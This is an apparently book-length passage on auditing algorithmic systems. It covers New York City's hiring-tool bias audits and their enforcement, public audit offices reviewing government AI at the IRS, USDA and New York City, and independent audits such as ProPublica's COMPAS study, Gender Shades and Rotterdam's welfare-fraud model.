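DCWP's rules cover a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, meaning the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two shops rent the same résumé-ranking software. One lets the ranking decide who gets an interview, while the other gives equal weight to the ranking and the manager's opinion. Only the first shop needs an audit, and someone who applies to both can't tell which shop that is.

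Industry lobbying helped shape this definition, according to Groves and colleagues (2024), who analysed public comments on the draft rules and interviewed auditors about their work under the law. Gerchick and colleagues, summarising the study, add that lobbying also influenced which groups the audits cover. The law leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, although discrimination on those grounds has long been a concern in hiring.

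Wright and colleagues studied how employers used this freedom about five months after enforcement began. They had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, as a job seeker would. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

The study can't show whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the definition didn't cover theirs. Others may have been looking for an auditor, or may have had an audit and chosen not to publish it. A few may have posted an audit that the students didn't find. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one.

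An employer with a bad audit result also has a financial reason not to publish it. The researchers calculate that breaking the law costs at most $547,500 a year, based on the top daily penalty for a single violation. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. No federal body has promised to protect employers who publish unfavourable figures under a local law.

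The published results probably look better than those of hiring tools in general, because they come from employers who accepted that the law applied to them and were willing to publish. The students' search found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers responded to the law by giving up the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. That might help applicants if the tools were biased, but it might also return the decision to human recruiters, and no law requires employers to measure or publish recruiters' biases.

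### The data behind the ratios

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. There was no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits if each tool and job position is counted separately. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy group, but the team published its data and code so others can check the analysis.

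Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of how a tool had treated real candidates. The rules let auditors pool these records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some results from the same underlying analysis, which the rules may well permit. But a Burlington applicant may not learn from shared results how Burlington uses the tool, because another company may set a different pass mark.

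Another 16% of reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Two of these audits could not show how the tool treats real people, because in one the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in the other the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed described serious difficulty getting the data they felt they needed from employers and vendors. They also feared that the law's loose wording would let bad actors select favourable data or comply in a way that defeats the law's purpose.

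The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits, or the auditor in 3.4%. Some employers posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results unless someone had saved them. This makes it hard to tell whether a tool has improved from year to year.

### What auditors did with their discretion

The rules tell auditors which ratios to calculate but leave much else to them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses Local Law 144 as its main example of auditors having to work out for themselves how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

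Auditors can choose to do more than the law requires. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), practising auditors treat a review of the client's governance and risk assessment as necessary for a rigorous bias calculation. The auditing firm Eticas instead automated the work. Its *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes a "lite" version of the firm's main software that measures bias as the law specifies, "at a fraction of the cost of manual auditing services". Low prices may persuade small employers to comply. But an employer that only wants to meet the legal minimum has little reason to pay for a governance review, so firms that offer one may struggle to compete.

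Nobody seems to have reliably checked the published audits. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. These ratios generally arose because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some reports, a group's stated selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table.

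At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because the reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, and 4% of 30 is roughly one low ratio per report. With so many comparisons, some of them between small groups, a few low ratios will appear by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate, while the others showed no clear pattern. These results justify a closer look at particular tools, but the law doesn't require one.

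Some companies nevertheless drew firm conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently left out the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which the vast majority of applicants had no recorded sex or race. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Its clients may all have had good tools, or clients with bad results may have kept those results private. The firm may also have been lenient with paying clients, as Gujarat's environmental auditors were.

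### How the comptroller tested the enforcement

The state comptroller's office examined DCWP's work on Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published Audit Report 2024-N-6 in December 2025. The fullest summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which stands to gain business from stricter enforcement and produced about a fifth of the bias audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. The comptroller's office also audits the city's own use of AI, as McDonough reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

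The comptroller's staff interviewed officials and read DCWP's procedures. They also tested the complaints system by phoning 311, the city's general helpline, and posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

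DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT vendor, reports two in two years. The misrouted calls are one possible reason. A more basic one is that applicants can't easily complain about a missing audit if they don't know that a tool screened them or whether the law covers the tool.

The comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's check of 32 companies, taken from lists published by Cornell University and the ACLU. DCWP had found one problem. From the same material, the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published their results.

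The comparison is strong evidence that DCWP's reviews were too shallow, because both teams examined the same companies. It is much weaker evidence about employers in general. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the sample left out every employer that had ignored the law entirely. The 17 potential violations are also unproven.

DCWP had drawn up an "Enforcement Workbook" for its investigations but didn't use it for these reviews. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the agency also didn't consistently consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had agreed to provide technical help.

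In June 2025, then commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that DCWP was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to fill the gap (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga described an "education-first approach" to enforcement. The lack of expertise and resources seems to explain why the agency started slowly, but not why it left a workbook and another department's experts largely unused.

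Accounts differ on whether DCWP could look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely attempted it. Either way, DCWP needed no special powers to read the audits employers had posted online.

The comptroller made 13 recommendations, including clear instructions for complainants, staff training, central tracking of complaints, structured reviews of bias audits, regular use of the city's technical experts, and a search for violations that nobody has complained about. DCWP agreed to carry out ten in full and one in part. It would not research why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found, although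 it might look at some.

### Is non-compliance widespread?

DCWP told the comptroller that it didn't believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. *Null Compliance* gives this position some support. Outsiders can't prove that an employer with no audit is breaking the law, and the law's definition of a hiring tool is narrow enough that many employers may be exempt. Other employers have stopped using the tools.

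But DCWP's own records are not enough to establish that compliance is good. The lack of complaints is weak evidence because most test calls were misdirected, and the agency's review of 32 companies apparently missed problems that another team found. DCWP also rejected the recommendations most likely to produce better evidence about compliance.

The law requires employers to disclose when they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date in 86% of the published audits. This is a minor breach, and an employer might have given the date somewhere else. The researchers also found 25 reports from 2023 but could identify a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, and some second audits may not yet have been due when the search ended. DCWP could have resolved most of these cases by writing to a dozen companies.

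The evidence suggests that breaches of the publication rules are common among employers that publish audits. Nobody knows how many employers illegally publish nothing, and outsiders can't find out by searching more. Someone with legal authority would have to ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the results. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before they use a covered tool, and that the agency keep all audits on a public website. A register would make audits much easier to find and compare, but it would not identify employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt unless the law also required employers to declare the tools they believe are outside its scope.

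### A more active agency in 2026

Since the comptroller's audit, DCWP has gained a larger budget, more staff, a Research and Analytics Division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In a client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher and more technical investigations and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. It also says that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could in principle overcome null compliance in individual cases.

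It isn't yet clear how much of this new effort will go to Local Law 144. WilmerHale describes an early focus on pricing, subscriptions, algorithmic decisions and worker protection, so hiring audits are one priority among several. Levine has called enforcing existing laws a main part of the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026).

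The legal duties appear unchanged. DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still listed the same requirements in August 2026. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees, but it won't fix the gap in the definition or replace the median measure.

Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. It also requires employers to tell employees about the AI they use, but has postponed its detailed rules on these notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but replaces the bias audit with more detailed notices. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination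 cases. This gives employers a reason to test their tools that Local Law 144 does not provide, though they will probably still prefer to keep bad results private.

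## Public audit offices that examine government use of AI

The New York State Comptroller audits how New York City agencies use AI, and other public auditors do similar work for national governments. The agency under audit doesn't choose or pay these auditors, so they avoid the conflict of interest that distorted Gujarat's pollution audits. But they usually can't order an agency to change anything.

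Public audit offices have many government uses of AI to examine. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites 3,611 uses in the US federal government's 2025 inventory, and agencies classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact.

### Independent of the agency, without power over it

A country's national audit office is also called a supreme audit institution. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) describes these offices as the official bodies that audit a government's use of public funds, and argues that they will soon need to audit its AI as well. In the Netherlands, this office is the Court of Audit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this work for the US Congress, and comptrollers do it for many states and cities. New York's state and city comptrollers are both elected,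 so neither depends on the governor or the mayor for the job.

An inspector general works closer to the agency it audits. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) is part of the US Treasury, as is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency it audits. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes the office as independent, with a specific mandate to oversee everything the IRS does to administer federal taxes. TIGTA resembles the internal audit unit that Schuett proposes for frontier developers, except that it reports to Congress and publishes its findings.

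Public auditors can also see systems that outsiders can't. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), auditors examined an IRS inventory that listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research and development, so the public list could have included at most 61.

A good argument for limiting public auditors to recommendations is that an auditor that could redesign an agency's systems would soon be auditing its own decisions. But an agency can refuse a recommendation, as New York City's consumer protection department did when the comptroller asked it to look for violations of the hiring law without waiting for complaints. The auditor then depends on legislators, journalists or voters to put pressure on the agency.

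### From a list of systems to a follow-up

Audit offices developed their current standards without AI in mind, as Brand and colleagues point out, so they have to adapt a procedure they use for other government programmes.

| Step | What the auditor tries to establish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which systems the agency uses | The agency leaves some out |
| Selection | Which systems could do the most harm | Pressing requests crowd out risky systems |
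| Criteria | What laws, policies or standards require | The rules are vague, or conflict |
| Controls | Whether staff carried out the required checks | Staff kept no records, or kept records of poor checks |
| Data and model | Whether the system works and treats people fairly | The auditor lacks the skill or the access to test it |
| Findings and response | What the agency accepts and promises | The agency agrees but changes little |
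| Follow-up | Whether the agency kept its promises | Years pass before anyone looks |

The inventory matters most, because auditors who use it to choose systems can't choose one that isn't listed. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture, started from the department's inventory for fiscal year 2024. The department reported about 84 uses of AI and relied on its staff to declare them once a year. According to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*, the inspector general warned that such self-reporting can create "a false sense of security" and contribute to "shadow AI", meaning tools that people use without the organisation's knowledge. The department accepted all four recommendations, which included updating the inventory continually and assessing the risks of any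 AI technology before allowing it on the department's network.

Auditors can use network records to check which AI tools staff use without relying on what staff declare. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* recommended that the IRS keep using traffic logs to identify visits to external sites, and restrict access to those sites, to prevent sensitive information from leaking through generative AI. An auditor could use the same logs to see which tools people use, but they would not reveal an AI component inside software that the agency runs on its own computers.

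TIGTA chooses audit topics by looking for high-risk or emerging issues. TIGTA's *Annual Program Plan* (2025) lists other influences on its choices, including earlier findings, referrals from its investigators, requests from Congress and suggestions from the leaders of the IRS and the Treasury. The law also requires some reviews. Consulting agency leaders is sensible because they may know which projects are in trouble, but they could also steer auditors away from an embarrassing system. TIGTA's freedom to choose other topics is therefore an important part of its independence.

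The Dutch Court of Audit has written its own framework of criteria for auditing AI and has applied it to systems used by the Dutch government. The 2024 version covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. Auditors assess ethics within the other four areas, looking at human autonomy, fairness, prevention of harm, and whether people can understand the system. An auditor examining a system for assigning benefits might check who is responsible for it, whether the data are suitable, whether the agency may lawfully use them, and who can alter the software. Each of these checks could also raise a question about fairness.

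Brand and colleagues call the Dutch framework very detailed but say it doesn't address the effects of AI on human rights in general. They would also examine bias and fairness separately, whereas the framework puts bias under the broad heading of "model and data". This second criticism is partly about presentation, because an auditor can test for bias under either heading. But with a separate heading, an auditor would be less likely to finish the technical checks without considering how errors affect different groups.

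US federal auditors can audit agencies against OMB's M-25-21 memo, which sets the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and against the agencies' own policies. An IRS policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses. It also lets a senior official overrule a decision that a system isn't high-impact, and certify a high-impact pilot to go ahead without one or more of the minimum practices. An auditor can check whether the official granted those exceptions properly, but an agency with a generous policy on exceptions would pass more easily.

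Audit criteria can also conflict. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs examined staff use of AI chat tools and found that leaders had put quick access to them first, according to FedScoop. The leaders wanted to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, which the memo M-25-21 encourages. But the inspector general concluded that they had failed to recognise how consequential the tools were, and so had not managed the risks as the same memo requires. The inspector general also argued that a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns could help prevent harm to patients. The leaders' priorities emerged from interviews, and a checklist would probably not have uncovered them.

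If an agency bought its AI system from a vendor, the auditor's access to the data and the model may depend on the audit rights in the contract.

### New York City, three years on

The state comptroller's first audit of the city's AI governance appeared in 2023 and covered January 2019 to November 2022. The auditors sampled agencies including the police, the Department of Education, the Department of Buildings and the Administration for Children's Services. They found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governance, as McDonough reported. Agencies had to report certain types of AI use each year, but the city had no rules or guidance on how agencies should use AI.

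Officials at the Department of Buildings told the auditors that they had no AI policies because the department didn't use AI. But Forum reported that the department let façade inspectors use AI tools to find defects, in addition to any hands-on inspection the rules required. It didn't ask them to disclose this. Buildings of more than six storeys need a façade inspection every five years, so an unreliable tool could affect public safety without appearing in the department's records as a city system.

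The comptroller recommended that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation adopt a unified AI framework, identify policy gaps, and put in place policies for an effective governance structure. In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, the comptroller found that the office had partly carried out all three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The findings describe the situation in April 2026.

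| Done or begun by April 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|
| Work on definitions of AI | Agreement on what counts as AI |
| Preliminary guidance on generative AI | A definition of acceptable use |
| A citywide steering committee | Requirements for approving AI tools |
| A process for assessing risk, still in development | Procedures for data quality and for monitoring accuracy and bias |
| Annual reporting of algorithmic tools | A complete inventory, and a formal process for public concerns |

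The city's progress was less even than the label "partially implemented" suggests. The office had done more on committees and guidance than on the controls that could stop a bad tool or detect one already in use. Some of the risk assessments were voluntary, and the city still relied on agencies to report their own systems. An agency that saw no risk in its software could therefore skip the assessment and leave the software off the city's list.

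The technology office replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The record number may reflect better reporting, wider use of AI or both. The inventory could still be incomplete, as the comptroller complained.

The state government has similar problems. In 2025 the comptroller found that New York State lacked an effective AI governance framework for its agencies and called for more training, guidance and oversight, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The audit came out just as the state's first chief AI officer started work.

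City Council laws passed in 2025 may fill some of the city's gaps. They require the administration to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyse the tools that agencies use, evaluate their risks and set up a way for the public to complain. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall told McDonough's publication, City & State, that work was moving ahead and the budget included six posts, but it had announced nothing further about the office's work or plans when McDonough reported on the follow-up audit.

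The new office will belong to the administration whose tools it examines, so it will be closer to an internal auditor than to the comptroller. That could help it examine systems early and often. But the comptroller would still need to check whether the office criticises agencies the mayor favours, and whether six people can do more than read the forms agencies send them.

### Two audits of the tax agency

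The IRS uses AI for tasks such as answering taxpayers' questions and choosing which returns to examine. GAO and TIGTA published audits of its AI in 2026. GAO looked at whether the IRS had the people and information to manage its AI, while TIGTA looked at whether it had followed the rules for high-impact systems.

GAO found that the IRS's AI inventory omitted some of the agency's uses of AI and didn't identify how the tools would bring benefits. The inventory had grown from 10 entries in 2022 to 129 by the time FedScoop covered the audit. In September, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) referred to hundreds of uses, so either the agency's use of AI had grown very quickly or the counts covered different things.

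GAO also found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. The IRS's research and analytics unit spent more than $58 million on AI in fiscal year 2024 and planned to spend another $32 million in fiscal year 2026. It had lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. The IRS had not identified the skills it needed or made a plan to fill the gaps, which GAO said increased the risk that its AI projects would fail.

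TIGTA's report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, is dated 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Programme managers and data scientists told TIGTA that they had checked the quality of the data behind the IRS's AI. The auditors then looked for evidence of these checks in the IRS's AI impact assessments. One of five cases had documents describing many testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation.

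Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole agency. Even if TIGTA had drawn them at random from a long list, the 95% confidence interval for the share without test records would run from about 28% to 99%. The finding is better evidence about the agency's procedures. Managers in the research unit acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but TIGTA found that they had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. The loss of staff may partly explain this.

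Without these records, nobody outside the team can tell whether a check was careful, and a new employee might not be able to repeat it. TIGTA warned that the lack of written procedures could lead to inaccurate, biased or unreliable results. The missing records don't prove that the data were bad or that the checks never took place.

The IRS research unit that produces the agency-wide AI inventory is also one of the agency's most active users of AI, so it helps decide how much the rest of the agency, and any auditor, can learn about the unit's own systems. The independent reviews that IRS policy calls for could correct this problem, provided the reviewers come from outside the unit.

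The IRS accepted TIGTA's recommendation on data quality and said it had already implemented it. It also agreed to follow OMB's rules on risk management and promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use "as of November 2026". This implies that the agency had been running some of these systems without a finished assessment. TIGTA would need to do a follow-up review to establish whether the new procedures improve the checks or only add documentation.

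### Paperwork, or the system itself?

Critics can fairly object that public auditors spend much of their time checking whether documents exist. Caputo argues more broadly that in US administrative law, courts and legislators could not easily judge the substance of complex expert decisions, so they increasingly checked whether agencies had followed procedure, and the procedures multiplied until they too were hard to understand. The September audit of the IRS fits this pattern, at least in its findings about data. So do the New York City audits, which concern rules and inventories more than the performance of particular tools.

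In other audits, auditors examined what the AI did. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed a chatbot in the IRS's Automated Collection System, which pursues unpaid taxes. It identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the chatbot gave too little information or failed to recognise what the user had typed, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of responses and questions. But unlike a finding about missing paperwork, these findings identify specific faults in the chatbot that the agency can fix.

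The auditors also examined the employees who answer live chats. Managers treated live chat as a pilot until June 2025, so they didn't use reviews of these conversations in employees' performance appraisals. They planned to start in April 2026. A service can affect taxpayers while it is still officially a pilot, so auditors have good reason to check how long a pilot has lasted.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* found that the chatbot on MyCity, the city's online portal for public services, appeared "unable to provide accurate or consistent information". The city had spent $100 million on the whole system, and the technology office had asked for another $81 million in the 2026 budget. The comptroller blamed poor management of the project and its contracts. The audit could connect a fault that residents would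 notice to the way the city had spent their money, and public audit offices have the most experience in examining spending.

TIGTA used results in another way in a May 2025 report on the models that help select tax returns for examination. A high percentage of the examinations had ended with no change to the tax owed, according to Don't Mess With Taxes, and TIGTA proposed using the results of past examinations to improve the models. This comes close to a direct test of accuracy, because an examination shows whether the model was right to flag a return. It can't show how many incorrect returns the model missed, since nobody examined those. To estimate that number, an auditor would need the IRS to examine some returns at random.

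These cases suggest that public auditors can test a system when they can recognise a wrong answer. Wrong answers are easier to recognise from a chatbot that explains published rules than from a model that predicts which family needs help. Even when errors are easy to recognise, auditors need records to know which version they are testing and what the agency already knew about the system's faults. Checking paperwork is therefore a reasonable way to start an audit, but an audit that checks nothing else is weak.

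The complaint that audits arrive late is harder to answer. The first New York City audit covered a period that ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it could provide little information about the tools city employees would soon use. The follow-up was published four months after the date it describes. The Agriculture Department's inspector general reported in May 2026 on an inventory for a fiscal year that ended in September 2024. By the time an audit is published, an agency may have replaced the model, and people it harmed may have missed their chance to appeal.

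Publishing the criteria early can reduce the delay. Brand and colleagues want agencies to use audit frameworks to guide the design of a system as well as to test it after it has gone wrong. An agency that kept the records the Dutch framework calls for could find mistakes before launch and would be quicker to audit later. The auditor would not have to advise on any particular project, so it could still judge the result independently.

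Public audits have led to some changes, mostly in how agencies manage AI. New York City published an AI action plan after the 2023 audit, and the IRS says it now has standard procedures for checking data. Other pressures may have contributed to these changes, and neither is evidence that a system became more accurate.

Caputo would attach legal consequences to audits. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A major change to the model could count as a change to the rule it applies, and would then need a new public process. Courts would give more weight to an agency's AI-assisted decisions if it had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a reason to keep the kind of test records that TIGTA couldn't find. But it would also give them a reason to look for lenient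 auditors, so the proposal would work better if a public audit office rechecked some of the results.

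## Journalists, researchers and civil society groups as auditors

Outside auditors work without a contract, so the auditee can't narrow their question, keep their report private or refuse to hire them again. They can also study systems that no official body has examined. In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, called on the US Sentencing Commission to study the risk scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The commission did not launch a study, so the newsroom ProPublica did its own.

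This freedom comes with less access and less protection. Birhane and colleagues found that outside auditors typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation. Companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods, which are easier to attack when an auditor has had to guess how a system works. No client pays for the work, and the newsrooms in that review depend on foundations and private donors. An outside auditor can't order anyone to fix a fault and has to persuade the company, a regulator, a court or the public to act.

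### What each method can establish

Outside auditors have several ways to collect evidence without the auditee's cooperation.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records request | Asks a public body for scores, contracts or other documents | How a system treated real people | Covers mainly public bodies, which may refuse or redact |
| Paired test inputs | Submits inputs that differ in one respect, such as a name | Whether that difference changes the output | Invented cases may not resemble real ones |
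| Automated test accounts, or "sock puppets" | Runs software that poses as users of a platform | What the platform shows to different kinds of user | Software may not behave as people do |
| Donated data | Asks volunteers to share what a platform showed them | What real users saw | Volunteers may be unusual, and the data rarely explain the cause |
| Analysis of the full model | Obtains the model and runs it | How each input affects the result | Outsiders rarely get a copy |

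Testing AI systems with paired inputs follows the tradition of résumé experiments on job discrimination. If an auditor changes only the name and the result changes consistently, the name must be the cause. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to repeat each test many times.

Records and donated data show what happened to real people, but they are weaker evidence of why it happened. The Markup's Citizen Browser project used Facebook data donated by volunteers to investigate discriminatory advertising. Such data could show that men and women saw different job advertisements, but it would be harder to tell whether the advertiser, the platform's algorithm or the users' own behaviour caused the difference.

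### COMPAS and two ideas of fairness

The audits that did most to establish outside auditing examined scoring and classification systems that predate today's language models, but auditors still use the same methods.

ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, Northpointe's risk score, began with a public-records request. Reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was large, used COMPAS when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and was in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 who had been assessed before trial, matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who had been charged with a new crime within two years. In a random sample of 400, about 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

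COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and gives these results for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
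| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders wrongly rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk. Northpointe replied that the score was equally predictive for both races. ProPublica accepted in response that about 60% of both Black and white defendants rated higher risk reoffended, but pointed out that the errors still affected the two groups unequally.

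Both sides had their figures broadly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of equality generally can't hold together when one group reoffends more often than the other. Four quantities matter for each group:

- *p*, the share of the group that reoffends
- PPV (positive predictive value), the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend
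- FNR (false negative rate), the share of reoffenders rated low risk
- FPR (false positive rate), the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk

They are linked by a single equation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that, in both groups, a new score were right about 60% of the people it rated higher risk and missed 35% of reoffenders. By the equation, it would wrongly flag 45% of Black non-reoffenders and 28% of white ones. Better software could reduce the errors, but it couldn't make all three measures equal for the two groups unless its higher-risk ratings were always right.

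Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more. A judge may want "higher risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is Northpointe's standard. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly flagged, which ProPublica's standard requires to be equal across groups. Chouldechova shows that when a higher-risk rating brings a stricter penalty, unequal false positive rates lead to harsher average treatment of one group, even among people who would not reoffend. ProPublica's standard therefore seems more relevant when courts use a score to detain people, but the case for it is weaker when an agency uses the score to decide who gets extra help.

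ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if they were charged with a new crime. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the gap between 51% and 39% partly reflects policing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that ProPublica's two-year datasets included too many reoffenders, because ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years but kept those who had already reoffended. This makes reoffending look more common than it was and raises the 63% and 59% figures. It has little effect on the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

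ProPublica also calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. This claim is less secure, because age very strongly predicted the score and the calculation used only three age bands. If the bands were too broad, some of the effect of age could have looked like an effect of race.

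ProPublica published its method and data, so other people could find these problems and test rival definitions of fairness. The audit had less effect on the courts, some of which were still using COMPAS in 2025.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The researchers had only black-box access, so the quality of the audit depended on the photographs. They collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by sex and skin type, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the products misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, a gap that a single accuracy figure for all faces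 would have mostly hidden.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test to see whether the three companies had improved. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
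| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors. The comparison suggests that publicity helped, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, and may have improved more on similar photographs than on faces in general. Still, the size and timing of the changes make it hard to believe that the audit had no effect. Birhane and colleagues conclude from the case that a company is more likely to respond when an audit names it and makes a specific demand.

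A system that recognises all faces equally well can also be a better tool for surveillance, so a city needs more than an accuracy test to decide whether to buy or use one.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Outside auditors very rarely get the whole model. Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, obtained one from the city of Rotterdam and published its findings with WIRED and other partners in 2023. The city had used the model from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model calculated a risk score from 315 pieces of information about a person. It was trained on the records of about 12,700 people whom the city had already investigated.

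With the model on their own computers, the reporters could change one characteristic at a time, keep the other 314 fixed and record the new score. They could also create fictional people and compare their rankings. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, cite Rotterdam's system as an example of bias against immigrants.

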